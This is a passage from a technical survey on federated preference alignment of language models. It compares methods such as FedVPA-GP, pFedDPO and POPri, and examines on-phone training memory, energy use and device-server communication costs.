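In the DPO loss, Zhu and colleagues add the reward head's score gap between the preferred and rejected responses to the gap that DPO computes from the language model's probabilities. They rescale the head's gap to a similar size and increase its weight over the rounds. They want the head to compensate for DPO's poor generalization when clients' preferences vary widely. But the head does not generate text, and when it already ranks a pair correctly, the combined loss is small and the language model learns little from that pair.

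FedPDPO has reported average accuracy gains of up to 4.80%. In a preliminary simulation on a dataset about code vulnerabilities, ordinary DPO averaged 87.18% when clients held similar data and 80.27% when they did not, leaving room for improvement. FedPDPO requires much less communication than pFedDPO but lacks a convergence rate that depends on diversity. Every client takes part in every round, which suits the hospitals and companies that motivate the method.

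Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, in simulated federated training of Alpaca-7B. They did not personalize the models. According to Jiang and Sarkar, KTO did better on three benchmarks. It could also train on data that no longer came in pairs, which DPO cannot use. For phones, training on unpaired data may matter more than the scores, since people can rate one reply without reading a second.

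### A vector for each user

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, make the private part much smaller. All clients train one binary selector. Each client also has a latent preference vector z, called latent because nobody observes it and the client has to infer it from its own pairs. The selector outputs one number for "A" and one for "B", and a small network f turns z into an adjustment of both:

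$$\text{logits}(A,B \mid z) = \text{logits}_{\text{base}}(A,B) + f(z).$$

To infer z, the device runs both replies through the language model, subtracts the rejected reply's internal representation from the chosen reply's, and passes the difference to an encoder that all clients share. A few choices leave the user's taste uncertain, so the encoder outputs a mean and a variance instead of a single value. These define a bell curve qᵢ, called the posterior.

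Training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_i}\Big[\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log p(\text{choice}\mid z)\Big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,p\big).$$

The first part is the usual prediction loss, averaged over values of z drawn from the posterior. The second part is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior p. The prior describes what the system assumes about a user before seeing any choices. This objective is the negative of the evidence lower bound.

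Suppose z is a single number, the user's weight on humor, and the prior is a standard bell curve around zero. A user with a weight of +2 would get a posterior with a mean of 2 and, say, a standard deviation of 0.5, which carries a penalty of 2.32. The prediction loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.37 per pair. With β at 1, ten pairs reduce the loss by about 3.3 in total, which is more than the penalty, but five pairs reduce it by only 1.6.

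With few pairs, the posterior therefore stays closer to zero than the user's real taste is. If that happens to most clients, their vectors carry little information and the shared network learns not to use them. Moving away from the prior then brings no benefit, and every client ends up with the same uninformative vector. Koo and colleagues report this failure, called posterior collapse, in FedVPL, their plain federated version of the method.

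### Borrowing a prior from other clients

Their remedy is a prior made of other clients' posteriors. After training, each client sends the server the mean and variance of its vector. In the next round, the server passes these to the new participants, and the prior for client i becomes

$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2),$$

a mixture of one bell curve per client from the previous round. If half the mixture lies around +2 and half around −2, the penalty for the user in the example drops from 2.32 to about 0.69, and five pairs are enough to justify the move. Each client also learns the weights wⱼ, so it can favor peers whose tastes resemble its own. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the choice of peers while keeping it trainable by gradient descent.

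A mixture can preserve differences between clients but does not create them. If all the posteriors still sit at zero, so does the mixture. Koo and colleagues therefore add a loss that pulls clients apart. The server sorts the clients' means into M clusters of equal size and assigns each cluster a prototype, a trainable point in the space of z. The added loss is

$$\|z-\mathbf{p}_{\text{own cluster}}\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|PP^{\top}-I\big\|^2,$$

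where P holds the prototypes as rows. The first part draws a client's vector toward its prototype, and the second keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another.

In the paper's plots, FedVPL's vectors are mixed together, while FedVPA-GP's form separate groups for helpfulness and harmlessness clients. The added loss has a weight of 1 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.01, so the separation is largely a direct result of that loss. The low weight on the penalty also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the collapse. Even if all 32 numbers in z moved as far as in the humor example, the weighted penalty would be 0.74, which two or three pairs would be enough to offset.

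After the rounds, the server labels replies and runs DPO as in FedBis, except that the selector uses a client's average vector and the language model gets the same vector as an extra input. Unlike FedBiscuit, this method should produce a single language model that answers differently for different users.

In the printed formula, though, the adjustment f(z) depends on the user's vector and not on the replies, so for a given user it adds the same amount to "A" on every pair. Someone who loves jokes needs a push toward A when the joke comes first and toward B when it comes second, but a constant push always favors the same position. Two clients with different vectors would therefore prefer the same replies, except for how readily they pick the first one.

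Training could hide this. The encoder reads the difference between the chosen and the rejected reply, so the vector for a pair can reveal which reply was chosen. For one model, Koo and colleagues remove the base numbers half of the time, which forces z to predict the choice alone. If the replies come in random order, z can do that only if it contains the answer. The server later uses each client's average vector, which no longer contains the answer. Either their code combines z with the replies in some other way, or the gains they report do not come from a personalized selector.

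### Helpful clients and harmless clients

The simulations used HH-RLHF. Half of the clients held only helpfulness pairs and the other half only harmlessness pairs. A GPT-4-class model compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The table gives the win rates in percent for Gemma-2B, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Method | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
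|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.34 / 83.12 | 44.15 / 78.45 | 41.22 / 75.33 |
| FedBiscuit | 51.65 / 82.45 | 46.21 / 78.12 | 43.44 / 76.05 |
| FedVPL | 66.82 / 89.15 | 56.41 / 84.34 | 53.25 / 80.42 |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21 / 96.34 | 64.48 / 95.12 | 60.15 / 92.45 |

FedVPA-GP outperformed the other methods in every comparison, including those with Qwen-2 0.5B. With 100 clients, it led FedBiscuit by more than 16 points on both measures.

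The method is robust to growing numbers of clients, as Koo and colleagues claim, but only for harmlessness. From 10 to 100 clients, its helpfulness rate fell by 13.1 points, compared with 8.2 for FedBiscuit. The fall may be because each client had fewer pairs, because each took part in fewer rounds, or both. The number of rounds stayed at 50, so the average client took part 25 times in the smallest setting and 5 times in the largest.

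Each evaluation used at most 30 answers. With 30, chance alone moves a true win rate of 60% by about 9 points in either direction. The paper's table gives error ranges of 1 to 3 points without explaining how they were calculated. The judge also always saw the trained model's answer as "Response A", so a bias toward the first answer would raise every win rate. That bias cannot explain the differences between methods, and a lead that appears in every setting is unlikely to be pure chance.

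The task was also a very easy test of personalization. There were only two groups, and Koo and colleagues set the number of prototypes to match. The groups' preferences also do not conflict the way those of two users with opposite tastes do. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from different conversations, so a single selector could apply one standard to requests for help and the other to harmful requests.

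Another experiment used uneven groups, with ten clients and Qwen-2 0.5B. When eight clients held helpfulness pairs and two held harmlessness pairs, FedVPA-GP scored 68.25 and 87.23, compared with 51.24 and 70.24 for FedBiscuit. This is surprisingly good, because clusters of equal size would place three of the eight helpfulness clients with the two harmlessness clients and pull them toward the wrong prototype. The high scores suggest that the prototypes matter less than the method's design implies, or that the judging could not detect the damage.

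### What a new user gets

FedVPA-GP can serve a new user without any training on the device. The phone runs the encoder over the user's pairs and averages the results. Koo and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated clients, of which 10 trained the selector and the other 10 only inferred their vectors. FedVPA-GP scored 65.28 on helpfulness and 94.25 on harmlessness for the clients that had trained, and 63.16 and 91.23 for the new ones. FedVPL scored 7 points lower on helpfulness and 8.6 lower on harmlessness for the new clients than for the trained ones. FedDPO and FedBiscuit changed by less than a point, as expected, since they have nothing to infer for a new client.

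With two groups, inference only has to identify which group each newcomer belongs to. In the humor example, a person with a taste of +2 is 7.4 times as likely to pick the joke as a person with −2. If both tastes are equally common, someone who picks the joke three times in a row is about 400 times as likely to have a taste of +2 as −2. Real tastes vary by degrees and along many dimensions, so a few pairs would narrow them down far less. The newcomers in the test used all of their local pairs, and Koo and colleagues did not vary how many they had.

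With pFedDPO, a new user downloads the base and starts with an empty adapter. In the four-user example, the base has a weight of +0.5, so it recommends the humorous reply with 62% probability until training on the user's own pairs changes that. In the DistilGPT-2 setup, the adapter has 147,456 weights, compared with 32 numbers in a FedVPA-GP vector. Jiang and Sarkar did not test new users, and an adapter trained on thirty pairs may learn little beyond those pairs.

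One compromise is to start each user from a model shared by similar users. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) tests this with only 20 examples per client. Clients train an aligner, a small model that adjusts a language model's responses. Each client weights several objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and the server groups clients by the objectives on which they are least satisfied. Each group trains a shared starting point, partly by simulating short runs of local training on a few examples. A new client picks the starting point that fits its weights and adapts it.

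In a preliminary simulation with 15 clients and a 3-billion-weight Llama model, this raised hypervolume, a combined score for the three objectives, from 0.728 with local-only training to 0.820. Hypervolume is higher when a set of models offers better trade-offs between the objectives. But the users had to state their priorities as numbers, which is more information than a phone gets when a user taps the better reply.

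An encoder can place a new user only among the tastes in its training data, so someone with a rare preference may get the vector for the nearest common one, however many pairs they provide. A locally trained adapter doesn't have this limit but needs more pairs. A device could start with an inferred vector and train an adapter once the user has made a few hundred choices, but none of these simulations included that.

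## Can a phone do the training?

Every design so far assumes that a client can run training steps on a language model, but the simulations ran on server GPUs, so they don't show whether a phone can. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that a high-end phone can train a LoRA adapter for a model with 3 billion weights, though a long run takes hours and can empty the battery. None of these measurements used preference pairs, so the resources needed to train on pairs have only been estimated.

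### What training needs beyond answering

Training a model takes more memory than running it. When a phone answers a question, it can discard most of each layer's results, called activations, as soon as the next layer has used them. Training keeps the activations until the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. It also needs a gradient for every trained weight, and the usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each of those weights. Training on preferences also requires processing a second response for each prompt.

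Training all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision would take 24 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer state alone. Phones have between 4 and 16 GB of memory and have to share it among all their apps. Three techniques reduce the need:

- LoRA leaves only a few million weights that need gradients and optimizer state.
- Quantization stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each instead of 16.
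- Gradient checkpointing saves only the input of each block of layers and recomputes the block's other activations during the backward pass, at the cost of one extra forward run.

The table gives a rough estimate for training a 3-billion-weight model on one text of 1,024 tokens. The estimate assumes 36 blocks that pass on 2,048 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a rank-8 adapter on two matrices per block. The figure for activations inside a block comes from measurements in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026).

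| Item | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with their scaling factors | 3 billion × 4.5 bits | 1.7 GB |
| Adapter weights, gradients and optimizer state | 2 million × 4 values × 4 bytes | 0.03 GB |
| Saved inputs of all blocks | 36 × 1,024 × 2,048 × 4 bytes | 0.3 GB |
| Activations inside one block | 282 MB | 0.3 GB |
| Output layer, with gradients | 1,024 × 128,000 × 4 bytes × 2 | 1.0 GB |
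| Total | | 3.3 GB |

The measured peak for a model of this size was 4.1 GB, and temporary buffers probably account for most of the difference. Without checkpointing, the activations alone would take about 10 GB.

The output layer uses a lot of memory because a language model calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary at every position. A reward model outputs one number per text, so it needs almost none of that gigabyte. A binary selector needs output scores only at the last position. This is another reason to train a judge on the phone instead of running DPO on a language model of the same size.

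### Lowering the peak with software

In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) got peak memory much lower on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has 8 GB. Their software keeps the compressed weights in the phone's storage and loads and decompresses one block at a time. It also writes the checkpoints to storage and deletes each one after the backward pass has used it. The table gives results for a single text of 256 tokens and a rank-16 adapter.

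| Model | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 320 MB | 3.9 s |
| Gemma 3 1B | 569 MB | 9.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 662 MB | 18.0 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,029 MB | 28.6 s |

Decompression took about a third or more of each forward pass. Memory use peaked at the output layer and the loss, which supports the estimate above. Song and Tang timed only ten steps per setting, too few to show what happens when the phone heats up. They ran their tests of how well the models learned on a server.

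Another method avoids the backward pass. It nudges the adapter weights at random, runs the model forward twice and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. In tests, this saved little memory (554 MB instead of 662 MB for the 3B model), and after 100,000 steps the models were still worse than after 1,000 steps of ordinary training.

Android results are less encouraging. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents training software for Android that does not yet use the phones' accelerators. On two phones with 8 GB of memory, Geng, Zhao and colleagues could train a 0.5-billion-weight model only after turning on checkpointing and a slower form of attention that takes less memory. On a phone with 16 GB, Gemma 3 1B needed 8.2 to 9.0 GB for batches of eight 128-token texts, about fifteen times the memory Song and Tang needed for one 256-token text. The software and the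 batch size can evidently matter more than the size of the model.

Geng and colleagues also ran the longest trial with real users. For three months, 28 students used a health assistant whose 0.5-billion-weight model trained on their phones at night, on questions and answers built from their smartwatch records. GPT-5.5 scored the trained models above the original in all five question categories. The answers came from templates, so some of the gain may be due to the models learning the expected form. The trial still shows that repeated training on people's own phones is possible, though each student's model trained alone, without a server averaging the results.

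### Complete runs on an iPhone 17 Pro

Geyko and colleagues were the first to measure complete training runs of a model with several billion weights on a phone. They trained a rank-8 adapter for a 4-bit version of SmolLM3-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro, with checkpointing at every block and one text per step. Each run made three passes over one user's history of product reviews and ratings. In each example, the model predicted the rating of one review, with up to four of the user's earlier reviews in the prompt.

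The phone has 12 GB of memory, but iOS ended the training process when it used more than about 6 GB. The table gives peak memory use in megabytes.

| Model | Checkpointing | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | No | 4,655 | Ended by iOS | Not run |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 2,449 | 3,179 | 4,125 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5,560 | Ended by iOS | Not run |

Apps also need special permission from Apple to use this much memory. Without it, iOS ended the 3B run at 750 tokens.

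Run time depended almost entirely on the number of tokens, at about 0.011 seconds per token. Training on a history of 405 records took 1.9 hours, and on one of 987 records, 7.2 hours. Each run started at about 166 tokens per second, but iOS slowed the processor as the phone heated up, and the speed settled between 83 and 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes. A step on 500 tokens therefore takes about 3 seconds on a cool phone and nearly 6 on a hot one.

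Geyko and colleagues tried to keep the phone cooler with pauses of one or three seconds after each step, and with two minutes of rest after every ten minutes of training. Every schedule completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

Training used about 0.04 joules per token, so a full battery lasts about 1.3 million tokens. The 405-record run used 47% of a charge. The 987-record run began with a full battery, and the phone shut down a little over halfway through. These figures are approximate because the battery readings were only available in 5% steps.

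Most of the computation was in the frozen model, which each training step runs forward and backward. The adapter accounted for only 4% of the time per step at first, so making it smaller saves little time. Training only the last 18 of the 36 blocks cut the time by about 40% because the backward pass could stop halfway. In a server test on a different task, tagging movies, this kept 88% of the gain from a user's adapter when averaged over questions, but only 64% when averaged over users.

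Training with the frozen model also exposed a problem in MLX, Apple's software for running models. The backward pass reads the compressed weights in a different order from the forward pass and needs its own routine to do so quickly. MLX contained such a routine, but it had errors and MLX never called it. With the routine repaired, the 405-record run on battery took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy. Geyko and colleagues checked ten other systems and found a fast routine for this step in only one, so other software may be considerably slower.

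iOS itself is a further obstacle. On this phone, it denied GPU access to apps in the background, so the training app had to stay open with the screen on. A phone that trains for two hours is therefore unavailable for anything else, and training overnight means leaving it open on a lit screen. Android allows long-running work in the background. A charger removes the battery problem, but the plugged-in runs were 5 to 10% slower.

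On the movie-tagging task, with 100 users, training personal adapters on a phone worked about as well as training them on a server. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 48.6% with phone training and from 36.1% to 48.8% with server training. Most users had fewer than 100 records, and they gained only 0 to 4 points on average, while the eight users with more records gained 17. In the server tests, movie tagging was the only one of seven tasks where personal adapters made a large difference.

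### What a preference pair would add

If the phone holds the computation graphs for both responses of a pair at once, two 512-token texts should need about as much memory as one 1,024-token text, which is 4.1 GB for the 3B model. By extrapolation from the measured peaks, two 1,024-token texts would need roughly 6 GB, and iOS would probably end the run.

Processing the responses one at a time avoids this. With checkpointing, the second response adds only its saved block inputs, about 0.3 GB for 1,024 tokens. DPO also needs each response's probability under a fixed reference model. The phone can calculate these probabilities once per pair and store them as two numbers.

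Training time should grow with the total number of tokens. If a user has thirty pairs of 350-token texts and the phone makes three passes over them, it processes 63,000 tokens. That would take 6 to 12 minutes, depending on how hot the phone is, and use less than 5% of a full battery charge.

The simulations trained for much longer. In FedBis, a client took 30 steps on batches of 32 in each round. At 400 tokens per pair, that is 384,000 tokens, which would take a 3B model about 70 minutes and 28% of a battery charge. A 0.5B model might need about 15 minutes, based on the step times that Song and Tang measured. But if a user had only thirty pairs, the phone would train on each one 32 times per round, and the model might memorize them. For most users, the number of pairs will limit training before the phone's speed does.

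### Producing an adapter without training on the phone

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, built one that reads examples of a user's writing and outputs a LoRA adapter for that user. The phone only has to run models forward:

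1. The phone's own language model, with an extra adapter attached, reads the user's examples and turns them into a single vector.
2. A set of small networks turns the vector into the matrices of a personal adapter, by mixing matrices that the hypernetwork learned in training.
3. The phone attaches the personal adapter to the language model and can delete the hypernetwork.

For Gemma 3 1B with a rank-4 adapter, the phone has to download 14.1 million extra weights for the hypernetwork, which produces an adapter with 630,272 weights. Engineers train the hypernetwork in advance on examples from many users. They use some of each user's texts to produce an adapter and others to measure how well it works.

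Augenstein and colleagues used public data to compare it with one adapter shared by all users, examples of the user's writing in the prompt, and local fine-tuning. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the user's actual text, for Gemma 3 1B with rank-4 adapters.

| Task | Common adapter | Examples in the prompt | Local fine-tuning | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 33.06 | 32.57 | 33.27 | 34.08 |
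| Reddit posts | 26.68 | 23.06 | 26.84 | 27.70 |
| Titles of research papers | 41.23 | 41.03 | 41.29 | 41.74 |

Across two models, two adapter sizes and the three tasks, the hypernetwork beat local fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. With another user's examples, its score on Amazon reviews fell to 31.93, below the common adapter's, so it uses the examples it is given.

Augenstein and colleagues gave local fine-tuning only eight examples and two training steps, which they defend as typical for phones. The result favors the hypernetwork for users with very little data, but it doesn't show which is better for someone with several hundred examples. They also call training on a phone computationally prohibitive, but the iPhone measurements contradict this. Eight texts of 1,500 tokens would take about two minutes at the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on a larger model.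 Augenstein and colleagues do not report how long the hypernetwork takes on a phone.

The hypernetwork is expected to fail for users unlike anyone in its training data, and serving them would require fine-tuning. The encoder in FedVPA-GP has the same weakness. Training the hypernetwork also requires other people's examples, and the proposal is to do this in secure hardware on a server. It was tested on writing samples, not preference pairs, but in principle it could read a user's pairs and output an adapter for a reward model.

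### Looking up preferences instead

A phone can also store what it knows about a user and look it up when needed, without changing any weights. *From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) describes a system called EPIC that uses a list of the user's preferences to filter the documents, web pages and conversations that pass through the phone. For each item that resembles at least one preference, a language model checks that it is relevant and writes a short instruction on when to use it. When the user asks a question, EPIC combines the question with the closest preference, finds the best-matching instructions and adds the linked items to the prompt.

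With Llama-3.1-8B on a server, 54% to 88% of the answers followed the user's preferences, depending on the test. The best ordinary retrieval system averaged about 19 points lower. Another language model graded the answers. The stored index took up 0.3 to 4.5 MB, and finding the right entries took 5 milliseconds on a Galaxy Z Flip 6. Processing each new item took about 250 milliseconds.

Lee and colleagues did not compare EPIC with fine-tuning in their main tests. The closest evidence is from Geyko and colleagues, who used a simpler form of retrieval that adds similar past records to the prompt. Using a personal adapter along with one retrieved record helped a lot with movie tagging but added less than one point on the two news tasks. Retrieval alone may therefore be enough for many uses.

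EPIC also assumes that someone has already written down the user's preferences. A phone that records only which of two replies the user tapped would first have to infer those preferences from the choices and write them down.

Retrieval and hypernetworks could replace the personalization phase but not the federated rounds, because neither sends the server anything that would improve a shared reward model.

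### Which of the studied models would fit

The federated preference studies trained models with between 82 million and 7 billion weights on simulated clients. The table compares those sizes with the sizes of models that have been trained on phones.

| Model size | Example from the federated studies | Could a current phone train it? |
|---|---|---|
| 82 million, all weights | pFedDPO | Yes. Weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 1.3 GB (estimate). |
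| 0.5 billion, adapter only | FedBis, FedGD | Yes, including some phones with 8 GB. |
| 1 to 2 billion, adapter only | FIRM, FedGD | Yes, on recent high-end phones with efficient software. |
| 7 billion, adapter only | FedDPO, FedBis | Only on short texts, if at all. |

For the first row, the evidence includes Geng and colleagues' training of every weight of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on a phone with 16 GB of memory. For the last row, the closest evidence is the 8-billion-weight model that ran out of memory at 512 tokens on the iPhone 17 Pro. A 7-billion-weight model would leave about half a gigabyte more memory free, perhaps enough for a 400-token pair. Keeping the weights in storage, as Song and Tang did, might make longer texts possible, but they tested nothing larger than 4 billion weights. There may be little need to train a 7-billion-weight model on a phone, since the 0.5-billion-weight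 selector in FedBis did about as well as the 7-billion-weight one.

These answers apply to expensive phones. If only recent high-end phones can take part, the shared model will mostly learn the preferences of people who can afford them. Small reward models and selectors would let more people join.

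## How much must be sent between device and server?

A phone that can train a small selector still has to download it and upload the result. The amount of data depends mainly on whether clients exchange a whole model or only an adapter. In each direction, one round moves

$$\text{bytes per round} = \text{parameters sent}\times\text{bytes per parameter}\times\text{participating clients}.$$

A parameter in the usual 32-bit format takes 4 bytes. The studies used simulated clients, so most of the totals below are calculated from their settings and exclude network overhead and failed transfers.

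### Whole models and adapters

pFedDPO is the expensive case, because its clients share the whole base model and keep only the small adapters to themselves. Jiang and Sarkar used DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, so each upload is 328 MB. Over the 80 rounds, a client uploads 26 GB and downloads another 26 GB. Its 120 preference pairs amount to about 60 KB of text, so a single upload is about 5,000 times as large as the data that stays on the device.

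The pFedDPO paper states that its private adapters add no traffic compared with FedDPO, which is true only if FedDPO sends the full model. Ye and colleagues sent an adapter with 4.194 million weights, or 17 MB. That is a twentieth of the size of a pFedDPO upload, although their language model is about 80 times as large as pFedDPO's.

The adapters for a small selector are even smaller. The smallest selector that Wu and colleagues trained, Qwen2-0.5B, has 24 layers. A rank-8 adapter for a d × k matrix has 8 × (d + k) weights. Wu and colleagues report the rank but not which matrices they adapted, so the table covers three common choices.

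| Matrices adapted in each layer | Matrix sizes | Adapter weights, all layers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attention matrices (query and value) | 896 × 896, 896 × 128 | 540,672 | 2.2 MB |
| All four attention matrices | two of each size above | 1,081,344 | 4.3 MB |
| Attention and feed-forward matrices | also three of 896 × 4,864 | 4,399,104 | 17.6 MB |

In the question-answering test, 10 of the 200 clients took part in each of 500 rounds, so an average client would take part 25 times. With the smallest adapter, it would exchange 108 MB in total, and all clients together would exchange about 22 GB. A single pFedDPO client would exchange 52 GB.

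This leaves out the frozen weights, which a phone needs before it can use an adapter. Half a billion weights at about 4.5 bits each take up 280 MB. A phone that joins only one round would exchange 4.3 MB of adapters and download 65 times as much in frozen weights, unless it already has the model for another purpose.

### What regrouping adds

FedBiscuit requires more communication than FedBis because the server sends every selector to every client at each regrouping. In the question-answering test, it regrouped four times, first after the 150 warm-up rounds and then every 100 rounds, and each regrouping took 600 downloads.

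| Test | Regrouping interval | Downloads in ordinary rounds | Extra downloads for regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, 200 clients | 100 rounds | 5,000 | 4 × 600 = 2,400 |
| Summarization, 53 clients | 50 rounds | 2,500 | 7 × 159 = 1,113 |

Regrouping therefore increases downloads by almost half in both tests but adds only a few loss values to uploads. With 2.2 MB adapters, it would raise the total data transferred in the question-answering run from 22 GB to 27 GB.

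Regrouping adds a modest amount of communication with 200 clients but far more with many phones, because the number of downloads grows with the total number of clients rather than the number in a round. Suppose a company has a million phones, of which 1,000 train in each round. Regrouping once would take three million downloads, six times as many as 500 ordinary rounds. The server could instead send all three selectors only to the phones that are about to train, and each phone could train the one with the lowest loss. This would triple the downloads in every round but would not require the other 999,000 phones to respond. But the server could then no longer make the groups equal in size across all clients.

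### Smaller messages and fewer rounds

Quantization can shrink the adapters further. Suppose a client's training changed one weight by 0.0013, and a 4-bit format can represent only multiples of 0.0005. The client can round the change to 0.0015 with 60% probability and to 0.0010 with 40% probability, which gives the right value on average. When the server averages the clients' updates, their rounding errors partly cancel. At 4 bits, the 2.2 MB adapter shrinks to 0.27 MB.

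Secure aggregation reduces the saving from quantization, because each encrypted number needs enough bits to hold the sum over all clients. Ten 4-bit values can add up to 150, which takes 8 bits, and a thousand can add up to 15,000, which takes 14 bits.

Sparse updates contain only the largest changes. If a client sends a tenth of the 540,672 values, it must also send their positions, at 20 bits each, so the message is 0.35 MB, about six times smaller than the full update rather than ten times. Clients usually save the unsent changes and add them to their next update, but a phone that takes part only once never sends them. With secure aggregation, the server can add up the hidden updates only if all clients send the same positions.

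Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jiang and Sarkar tested quantized or sparse updates, so their results don't show how much accuracy a preference model would lose with them. The closest evidence is a simulation in which Jiang and Sarkar tried adapter ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy on the clients' training pairs stayed between about 78% and 82%, with rank 4 best and rank 16 worst. This is mildly encouraging, because a rank-2 adapter is a quarter of the size of a rank-8 one. But the adapters in that test never left the clients, and the whole base model was trained along with them.

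Clients can also send updates less often and take more training steps in between. In the convergence bound for pFedDPO, the term 2D/(ηER) shrinks as the number of local steps E or the number of rounds R grows. Raising E from 3 to 9 makes this term about as small after 27 rounds as it was after 80, so a client uploads 9 GB instead of 26 GB. But the term for disagreement between clients triples, and one of the terms for gradient noise grows ninefold.

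Local steps can replace communication rounds only up to a point. When every client takes part, the theorem requires a step size η of at most 1/(16LE), where L measures how fast the gradient can change. At that limit, 2D/(ηER) equals 32LD/R, which does not depend on E because η must shrink in proportion as E grows.

The bound applies only to the shared base. A model that each user will personalize may benefit from long local training, as it did in simulations by Kim and colleagues.

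Using fewer clients per round also reduces traffic, but it can slow training badly. pFedDPO sends a fifth as much data with one client per round as with five, but in Jiang and Sarkar's simulation, the gradient norm with one client stayed near 1.0 throughout, far above its final level with five.

### Scoring the server's texts

Clients can avoid sending parameters altogether if they send judgments instead. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, propose a method called POPri, in which clients score texts that a language model on the server has written. Their aim is to train a small model that predicts the next word on people's devices. One round works as follows:

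1. The server gives a large language model 1,800 prompts and has it write ten texts for each. Every prompt contains three sample texts and asks for a fourth.
2. A smaller model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The server sends all 18,000 embeddings to the clients in the round.
3. Each client computes embeddings of its own private texts. It scores every synthetic text by its average cosine similarity to them, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.
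4. The client scales its list of 18,000 scores down if it is too long as a vector, adds random noise and uploads it. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total for each text.
5. For each prompt, the text with the highest total becomes the preferred response and the fifth-highest the rejected one. The server trains the large model on these 1,800 pairs with DPO.

After the last round, the large model generates a synthetic dataset, and the server uses it to train the small model, which is the only one that has to fit on a phone.

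Using the fifth-highest text is a compromise. The model learns little from a text unlike anything the clients write, while the second-highest text may rank below the top one only because of the noise. Hou and colleagues also found that cosine similarity worked much better than an earlier scoring method, in which each private text votes for its closest synthetic text. Under that method, most synthetic texts get no votes, so the choice between them is close to random.

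The paper calculates the costs for one client in one round, with DistilGPT-2 as the small model and 1,000 clients per round. The table converts the paper's parameter counts to bytes. Private Evolution is an earlier method that uses the clients' votes only to choose better examples for the prompts.

| Method | Download | Upload | GPU time, client | GPU time, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with the whole model | 328 MB | 328 MB | 4.8 s | Negligible |
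| Private Evolution | 2.8 MB | 7 KB | 0.0027 s | 326 s |
| POPri | 28 MB | 72 KB | 0.01 s | 13,548 s |

POPri's upload is about 4,500 times smaller than FedAvg's, but its server needs almost four hours of GPU time per round. If the FedAvg clients had exchanged 0.59 MB rank-8 adapters on DistilGPT-2's attention matrices, POPri's upload would be eight times smaller than theirs and its download 47 times larger.

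Sending the texts instead of their embeddings would cut that download to about 5 MB, because a 64-token text takes about 0.25 KB and its embedding takes 1.5 KB. Every phone would then have to compute the 18,000 embeddings itself.

Hou and colleagues tested POPri in simulations on two new public datasets, one of 57,000 biology abstracts from bioRxiv and one of 134,000 speeches and debates from the American, British and Canadian parliaments. Each abstract or speech represented one client. The table shows how accurately DistilGPT-2 predicted the next token. The methods in the middle three rows added noise to meet the same strict differential privacy guarantee, which limits what anyone can learn about a single client.

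| Training | bioRxiv | Parliaments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| FedAvg with noise | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Direct training on the private texts, no noise | 72.2% | 74.5% |

POPri closed 69% of the gap between no training and direct training on bioRxiv, and 48% on the speeches. FedAvg with noise closed about a tenth of the gap on both. FedAvg's clients have to add noise to 82 million numbers, compared with 18,000 for POPri, so much of the difference may come from the privacy guarantee, but the table doesn't include FedAvg without noise. POPri's accuracy hardly changed with the number of clients per round.

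However, no person chose between two answers in these tests. A high score means a synthetic text resembles what the client has written, which can differ from what the client likes to read. In principle, a phone could replace the similarity score with the score of a reward model trained on its user's choices. The server would then get DPO pairs that reflect the users' combined taste, and the majority's taste would outweigh an unusual user's, as with averaging. Clients can also score only the texts that the server's model writes. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only English and clients whose texts are all in Spanish. Those clients must still score 18,000 English texts, and their scores may push the model in a useless direction.

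### Asking one client for each score

In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a trained reward model on each client and use it to produce scores. Their method, Mixture-of-Rewards (MoR), trains vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It suits clients whose reward models can't be averaged because they have different architectures.

Each client first trains a reward model on its own preference pairs. The clients then jointly train a router, a small network that takes a question, its image and one response, and outputs a number for each client. Each client trains the router to select that client for its own pairs, so the router learns which client's data a response resembles, not which client's reward model judges best. The clients send the router's parameters to the server, which combines them with FedAvg.

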